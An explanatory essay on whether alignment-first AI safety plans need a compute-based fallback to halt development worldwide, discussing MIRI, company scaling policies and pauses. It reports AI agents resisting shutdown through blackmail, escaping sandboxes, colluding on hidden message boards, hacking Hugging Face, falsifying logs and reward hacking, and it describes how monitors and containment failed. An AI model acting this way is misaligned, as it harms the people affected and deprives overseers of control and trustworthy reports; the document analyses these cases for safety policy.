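# The criticism that alignment-first AI safety plans have no enforceable way to halt development through compute

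## Alignment-first plans, compute and the meaning of a fallback

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The companies that build the most advanced AI mostly have alignment-first plans, which aim to keep AI safe through alignment research, model testing and safeguards while development continues. Critics, most prominently at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, object that these plans contain no way to stop AI development worldwide if alignment fails. They want governments to create a way to stop it, and they think controlling the specialised chips behind advanced AI is the most practical method.

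The objection stems from concern about superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, which many AI companies openly aim to build. MIRI's researchers expect that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably cause human extinction, leaving nobody to try again.

### Training, inference and chips

A modern AI model is a collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Developers produce the weights through training, an automated process that adjusts them until the model does better on the material and tasks they give it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. They point out that nobody can set a goal in those weights by hand, the way a programmer corrects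 a line of code. Alignment is still a research problem because developers can only train the model further and look at how it behaves, and good behaviour in a test does not guarantee good behaviour in a situation unlike the training.

Inference is running a model after it has been trained, as happens each time a chatbot answers. The distinction between training and inference matters for any proposal to stop AI development, because a government could forbid training new models and still let people use existing ones. But the same chips can do both, so an inspector has to work out which one they are doing.

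Both jobs consume compute, the processing power that AI chips supply. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At that rate, one H100 would need about four billion seconds, or some 127 years, to train the model. A thousand would need about a month and a half, and longer in practice, because training runs never keep every chip at its peak. The largest runs use even more compute, which is why frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, needs thousands of chips.

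The chips are also expensive. By Scher and colleagues' figures, sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would have cost around $31 million, excluding buildings and electricity. Few firms can supply them. Nvidia designs the H100, but only the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research, from April 2026, calls this supply chain "brittle" and says this makes chips a promising point of control. It also warns that they will become less promising if the supply chain expands before governments act.

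AI also improves through better methods, however, and this algorithmic progress (reaching the same capability with less compute) cannot be counted at a factory as chips can. MIRI's researchers accept this and propose restricting some research as well as chips.

### An example of an alignment-first plan

One example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the plan he and his colleagues had when they founded the company. Anthropic would develop strong technical methods for shaping how its AI behaves, along with safeguards against misuse, and would build slowly enough to get these right. It would also publish its safety techniques so that competitors could adopt them, and argue for suitable laws. Amodei believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small".

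Amodei considers in a parenthesis what would happen if that belief turned out to be wrong: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The "we" here is Anthropic, and its promise, however sincere, does not bind OpenAI, Google DeepMind or a laboratory in China. Amodei also wants legislation and some coordination with China, and his proposals for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, go further than most of the industry had gone before. But he rejects a general stop, and the critics object that the capacity for one is missing.

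### Four things people call a kill switch

Much of the public discussion of stopping AI uses the phrase "kill switch" for very different things, so it helps to ask who is stopping what. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, Hall asked several researchers what the phrase means. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, compared it to the one big switch that turns off every machine in a factory, but said that for AI this was more an aspiration than a reality. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute thought the metaphor itself was the problem.

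Shutting down one model is the easiest case. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can cut the power or the network connection. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall. This works as long as somebody knows where the model is running. Once copies of the weights are on other people's machines, disconnecting the company's servers no longer stops every copy.

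A company can also stop one of its own training jobs, which delays or cancels a planned model. Anthropic did something close to this in November 2026, when it delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks but continued its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher.

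A national order to stop, by contrast, comes from a government and leaves the company no choice. A bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow such orders. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026), in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other senior officials, could then order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. Lieu stresses that the response is graduated, with shutdown as a last resort. The bill had not passed by late November 2026, when Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers particular dangerous systems, while Senator Bernie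 Sanders has pushed for a much broader measure, with a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Neither measure by itself would stop a developer in another country.

That leaves a worldwide halt, a coordinated stop to dangerous AI development in every country that could last years or decades. The criticism of alignment-first plans is about this kind of halt. When Vermeer told Hall that acting on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do", he was talking about emergency measures against a system that has already gone wrong, such as cutting its power or hunting it down across networks, rather than a halt. A halt would be an agreement among governments not to build certain systems, and they could spend years preparing for it. Such an agreement may also prove impossible, but for different reasons.

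The hardware for these four things could overlap. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip might need a message every minute from "the authorities" and stop working if it didn't arrive. A company acting as the authority for its own chips could use this to turn off its own models, while an international body with a list of every large data centre could use the same circuit to help enforce a halt.

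### Halt, off switch and fallback

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, distinguish a halt to AI development from the "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments impose one. Having this machinery does not commit anyone to using it, and Barnett and Scher think it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it chooses to. The off switch also includes the capacity to respond to emergencies, such as an AI system out of human control, but they consider emergency measures insufficient without the ability to maintain a long halt.

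A compute fallback is an off switch that works through control of AI chips and that governments hold ready in case alignment fails. The word "fallback" suits people who hope alignment will work and want insurance. It suits MIRI less well, because MIRI's preferred policy is a halt, and it asks for the off switch because the political will for a halt does not yet exist. Supporters of the same off switch can therefore disagree about whether to use it as soon as it is ready or hold it in reserve.

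### The critics, from 2023 to 2026

The idea of a stop reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. It also linked stopping AI to monitoring compute, though less prominently, by including the tracking of "large pools of computational capability" among the institutions it wanted governments to create.

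MIRI came to the same subject after long and discouraging experience with alignment research. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to reject this assumption, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. By the end of 2020, its leaders had concluded that their latest research push had largely failed. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would now probably come before research. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI or, where the will for that was lacking, an "off switch". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. The January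 update had described such policy efforts as very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than any other plan MIRI knew of. One colleague, Lisa, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the longer run.

In October 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group, released "A Narrow Path", a plan whose first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In May 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published Barnett and Scher's research agenda, which compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions. The agenda reflects the views of the team, not of MIRI as a whole. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement based on the team's preferred response, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition.

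The large developers mostly avoided talk of slowing down until September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed the essay by that evening. Amodei thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense when it was made, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. He now saw a use for an extra year or two, but stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

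The critics saw this as progress, but well short of what they wanted. They also differ in what they want. MIRI is prepared for a halt that lasts decades. Lifland, answering Amodei's second essay on December 1, favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China's government refused and seemed set on racing, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

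### The criticism and the main replies

Alignment-first plans let development continue on the expectation that alignment will succeed, but they provide no way to stop development everywhere if alignment fails. Governments should build a way to do this before they know whether they will need it. Controlling AI chips is the most practical option, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few suppliers can make them.

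One reply is that governments will never agree to a worldwide halt. Amodei expresses a similar doubt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The other reply is that a halt would only move development elsewhere. According to Berkowitz, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, promoted a similar argument in September, that slowing down lets less cautious adversaries catch up.

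## The argument that a plan relying on alignment needs a way to stop

The argument for a compute fallback has five premises, all of which appear in MIRI's publications:

1. Alignment may fail.
2. The failure may show before it is irreversible.
3. One developer's stopping does not stop the others.
4. Stopping all of them takes authority and physical means.
5. Those means take years to build.

If all five are true, governments should start building the means to stop before they know whether alignment has failed. MIRI considers the ability to stop "uncontroversial", and therefore thinks governments could build an off switch without first agreeing that a halt is necessary. On this view, even people who doubt the danger should want the option, but that seems too quick. An off switch requires governments to find and monitor the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that inspections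 could leak sensitive information and that governments could abuse the monitoring. Anyone who thinks the danger is small enough can reasonably decide that the option isn't worth these risks.

The argument also depends on how much warning comes before an alignment failure. If warnings always came years ahead, governments could wait for one before building an off switch. If they never came, an off switch held in reserve would be useless, and only a halt imposed without waiting for a warning would help. The case for having an off switch ready is therefore strongest if a warning is likely to leave enough time to use the switch but not enough to build it.

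### Whether alignment may fail

Few people in the field deny that alignment may fail. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei, who put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%, though he did not limit this to failures of alignment. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. People in the field disagree about how large the risk is and whether alignment research is reducing it.

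Anthropic has published the best evidence that it is. In one of the company's tests, a model handling a firm's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so in this test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short public account of the work.

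*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, longer technical version) describes first training an older model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining much the same temptation. Misbehaviour, averaged over three tests of this kind, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to 3%. The researchers then tried training on conversations quite unlike the test, in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. This is a real success, because a model that stops blackmailing people after practising giving advice has probably learned something fairly general.

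But Kutasov and colleagues also describe training that generalised poorly. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on made-up scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training, though, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) described a wider problem in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. He reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over to unfamiliar situations.

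Newer models also fail in ways that the blackmail test does not cover. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, among other failures. The Decoder reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) misbehaving at the major AI companies.

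All these results concern models that humans can still overpower. MIRI worries mainly about systems that humans could not, and tests on current models provide little evidence for or against that worry. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods will work on more capable models. They also do not believe these methods would stop a model from learning to "reward hack" (get a high score without doing the task properly) if its training encouraged that.

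### Whether anyone would notice in time

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best available evidence on how quickly a developer notices a failure, and reward hacking was a main cause of it. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may have no solution. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that when the agents got stuck, they found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, reached the internet through it, and looked for ways to cheat. They eventually broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

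Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of this effort was pointless because the agents already had a way to produce the hidden codes. They wrongly believed the automated grader would check how they had got them.

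OpenAI was slow to understand the incident. The first message appeared on 12 May, during training, and an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who later ran the security response did not learn of its significance. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed before anyone understood what the agents were doing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion and about seven weeks after the OpenAI team first saw some of the activity.

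OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after using the incident to improve its monitoring, so it probably makes the system look slightly better than it is.

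OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and it does support the premise that failures can become visible before they are irreversible, since the damage was limited and people found out. But MIRI warns that there is no guarantee of a warning shot before a calamity, and Amodei thinks that a more capable group of agents that was equally misaligned could have caused catastrophic damage. Writing in September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, it will soon be too dangerous for developers to take seven weeks to understand what they have seen.

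Anthropic, like OpenAI, noticed late. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and in July disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August.

Problems may also become harder to notice. Lindsey expects that reading models' outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. His team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Records can also be unreliable. Some of the agents in the July incident looked for ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Kutasov and colleagues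 warn that alignment training directly on scenarios like the test makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Some critics conclude that it is a mistake to wait for a warning sign before halting development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h. Slowing to 50 is not enough when the driver cannot see the edge, so the driver should stop. This argument for an immediate halt weakens the case for a fallback that governments use only after something has visibly gone wrong.

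### Why stopping one developer is not enough

A developer that notices a failure can stop its own work, as OpenAI did with some of its training after the July incident, but this does not bind other developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough figures for reaching the existing frontier, and getting from there to superintelligence could take longer. A report that Fudan University summarised similarly concludes that a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aim.

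Amodei's partial answer is what he calls the "Race to the Top". When a researcher joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This may well work for practices that a company can adopt while still competing, but it is much less likely to work for stopping development, because a company that stops gives up the competition.

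Stopping everybody therefore requires governments with the authority to order a halt, and some way to check that developers obey. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this need not mean shutting down all AI, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He has in mind strict limits on the most powerful general systems. Checking matters because governments don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues expect that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips, so declarations alone would reassure neither. A treaty without inspections might still hold if every government were frightened enough, but each would have to guess about the others' secret projects.

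The premise that these means take years to build is less well supported. MIRI says only that building them "could take years". Governments would have to locate chips that companies have already bought, agree on inspections and set up an institution to run them, and engineers have not yet developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips. But Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have physical access to the chips, and they believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. So the delay may be mostly political and logistical, and frightened governments might set up a crude version faster. If dangerous models already existed by then, however, governments would have to control the use of those models as well as the training of new ones.

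### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how the premises combine. Let *p* be the chance that alignment fails, *d* the chance that somebody notices in time if it does, *a* the chance that the authorities then act, and *h* the chance that the halt they order works worldwide. The fallback prevents a catastrophe only if somebody notices, the authorities act and the halt works. The chance of all three is *d* × *a* × *h*, so the remaining risk is

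*p*(1 − *d* × *a* × *h*).

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | *a* | *h* | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No way to halt | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A halt that usually works | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | about 0.15 |
| A halt that always works | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Better detection and readier authorities | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 0.07 |
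| Better alignment, no way to halt | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |

When *h* is zero, the risk stays at 0.20 however well a developer monitors its models and however willing governments are to act. This is the critics' complaint about alignment-first plans.

Building the machinery for a halt is not enough either. With a halt that works 80% of the time, the fallback removes only about a quarter of the risk. A perfect halt would remove only 30%, because there is still a 70% chance that nobody notices or that the authorities don't act. The fallback's chance of working is the product of three chances, so it can't exceed the lowest of them, which here is the chance that the authorities act. Raising that chance, *a*, by 0.1 would cut the risk by about one percentage point, while raising *h*, the chance that the halt works, by the same amount would cut it by 0.6 points.

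The last row of the table shows that halving *p* with no fallback leaves a risk of 0.10, which is lower than the 0.15 that the fallback achieves by itself. Alignment researchers could fairly cite this result, but they would be wrong to treat the two as alternatives, because doing both lowers the risk to about 0.08.

Under MIRI's preferred policy, development would halt before any failure shows, so *d* drops out of the formula. The remaining risk is *p*(1 − *a* × *h*), where *a* is now the chance that governments act without a warning. With the first set of numbers, this policy leaves less risk than the fallback if *a* is above 0.3. That chance depends on how much governments need to be frightened before they act, and people who fully agree about the technical danger can disagree about that.

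The formula leaves out several things, the largest being the harm a halt would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If he is even partly right, a long halt would lead to many preventable deaths, and governments might order one in the mistaken belief that alignment had failed.

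A fallback could also raise *p*, because developers who know that governments can halt all development might take more risks. In this example, a rise from 0.20 to a little over 0.26 would cancel the fallback's whole benefit. There is no evidence yet on whether developers would react this way, since no such fallback exists.

The formula also treats a successful halt as permanent safety, but a halt only delays the risk, because somebody will eventually want to resume and alignment could fail then too. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions only after alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving such problems, among other conditions. The value of *d* also has to be the chance of noticing the failures that matter. A system that knew it was being observed and hid its aims would probably be harder to catch than the July agents, which discussed their plans on a message board.

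### The reply that alignment is going well enough

If *p* were 0.01, the same fallback would reduce the risk by about 0.25 percentage points, and the surveillance might not be worth it. So a defender of alignment-first plans can accept every other premise and argue that alignment is likely to work.

Amodei gives the strongest current statement of this reply. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so AI development is not a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He adds that well-made AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. The blackmail results give him some support, as does a finding from OpenAI. Its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it added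 the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product, which the July tests had lacked. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also thinks that most current models are "pretty well aligned".

Hubinger nevertheless remains "very worried" about future ones. He made both remarks in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). Anthropic similarly describes the full alignment of highly intelligent models as unsolved, and says its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

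Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, and replies that getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

Even if the reply is right that the risk depends on developers' choices, a plan has to allow for developers who choose badly. Even a leading company sometimes does, as OpenAI did when it decided to run hacking tests without its usual monitoring. Amodei accepts this within the United States, where he wants the government to be able to block dangerous training, but the argument applies equally to developers abroad.

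### The reply that AI will automate alignment research

Another way to avoid a long halt is to have AI do the alignment research. If models become as good at research as people, a developer could run huge numbers of them at once and do years of work in months. A short pause might then be enough, or none at all. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) is part of a series of essays that makes automated alignment research central to solving the problem, and it is among the most developed statements of this hope. Scher and colleagues note that automating alignment research was the goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company has since disbanded, and is a focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

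Amodei makes the more modest case for a short slowdown. He hopes for an extra year or two, and thinks alignment work in that time could greatly reduce the risk. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

AI already helps with alignment in small ways. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write the advice conversations that worked well, then rewrite the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. A model trained on the original answers misbehaved in 19% of tests, compared with about 1% for one trained on the rewritten answers. But human researchers chose the problem, designed the procedure and checked the result against tests they trusted. AI did less well on a more open-ended job at METR. Investigators there had far too many transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents,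 which they describe as "often-unreliable".

Scher and colleagues answer the reply in the paper that presents their draft agreement. They allow that automated alignment research might work if developers had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are now, but they note that the companies have published no such plan. They give two reasons to expect trouble. First, the earliest AI systems with human-level abilities may not be able to solve alignment quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them means taking more of the risk that the research is supposed to remove. Second, the early systems may not be trustworthy. They would need to be either already aligned, and so willing to help, or misaligned but controllable enough to produce useful work. Scher and colleagues think each is unlikely at first sight, and that developers would find it hard to be justifiably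 confident in either.

The second reason is that humans would have to judge alignment research done by the same systems whose alignment is in doubt. This is the more serious problem because it doesn't depend on how clever the systems are. It is manageable when a test can settle the question, as it could with the blackmail scenarios. A claim that some method will keep a superintelligence safe is much harder to test, and an error could be fatal.

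Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how much time alignment needs. They also expect governments to want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if alignment turns out to be quick. Lifland is more open to a short pause as a first step, but he does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even taking into account the companies' plans for AI-accelerated safety research, which he calls "nebulous".

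Even if automation works, it mostly shortens the halt. Amodei hopes to use a year or two, but Scher and colleagues think the United States could gain only about six months by pausing alone. Unless the American lead is much bigger than they estimate, a slowdown of a year or two would still require China to slow down too, and some way for each country to check on the other.

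## What would make a developer stop today

In 2026, OpenAI halted part of its training twice and Anthropic postponed a large training run, each because its own leaders chose to. These decisions contradict the claim that the companies never stop, but it is harder to answer the charge that nobody could make them stop if their leaders preferred to carry on.

### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It made this promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

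In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this pledge. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026), every firm promise to delay depends on what competitors are doing. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on research. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The definition also covers a doubling in the speed of AI progress, if automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if the combined gain from more compute and better methods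 is normally ninefold a year, it would have to reach 81-fold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, it will delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

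Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival. If Anthropic and two competitors were each a few months from a highly capable model, and one competitor had weak safeguards, Anthropic would have no clear lead and could not say that all its rivals were being careful, so it would not be committed to delaying. This situation worries the critics most, and Anthropic thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

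Anthropic could still choose to stop. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026), but neither statement requires it to.

Anthropic's stated reason for the change is close to one of the critics' premises. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It thinks the best remedy is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

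Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what development follows from it. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve the assessment. In some cases outside experts must review the assessment and can publish their criticisms, but they have no veto. The policy sets no penalty for failing to stop, and the board can change its terms. Anthropic revised it four times between April and July 2026.

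### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop developing a model whose capabilities reach the level it calls Critical until it has established strong safeguards for the development itself. This applies even if OpenAI never releases the model. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

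This has already happened once, with OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical level and confirmed on September 1 that it had. It moved Astra into more secure computing environments and paused many jobs involving it, but let those that met the new requirements continue. By September 11 it had launched GPT-6 Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A model can therefore cross the framework's most serious threshold and reach the public about a month later, if OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough.

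In 2025, OpenAI also added a provision to its framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

OpenAI has since proposed stricter rules for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a score. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually become a safety case, the sort of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. For now, it describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

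OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. An internal Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring its models. The plan therefore has a fallback if alignment fails, but the fallback covers only OpenAI's own computers.

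Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a written case for the model's safety before releasing it. If the model could greatly speed up AI research, the company also conducts a review before using it internally on a large scale. Because these reviews happen once a model is ready to use, they are better suited to holding back a finished model than to stopping a training run. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

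| | What triggers a stop | Who decides | What stops | If the company carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A highly capable model, plus either a clear lead or careful competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Development and deployment | No penalty in the policy |
| OpenAI | A model at the Critical level, or weak safety evidence | Company leaders, with a board committee overseeing | Training, internal use or release | No penalty in the framework |
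| Google DeepMind (2025 text) | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case | Google's internal governance bodies | Release and some internal use | No penalty in the framework |

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI first paused work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced these measures on August 18.

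The pause did not leave many chips idle. After OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had roughly a quarter of the chips in the analysis before the restriction, and that the total fell by about 2%.

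OpenAI was trying to make work on one dangerous model safer, and moving chips to less capable models may have achieved that. But a government that wanted to halt dangerous development in general would have to know what the freed chips were used for next.

In August OpenAI also introduced a rule for serious alerts. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An incident of this kind happened on September 20, when an agent was working on a training task in an environment that was supposed to be offline. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot.

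OpenAI's monitoring, much improved since July, raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. That was five times as long as the August rule gave staff to rule out a false alarm.

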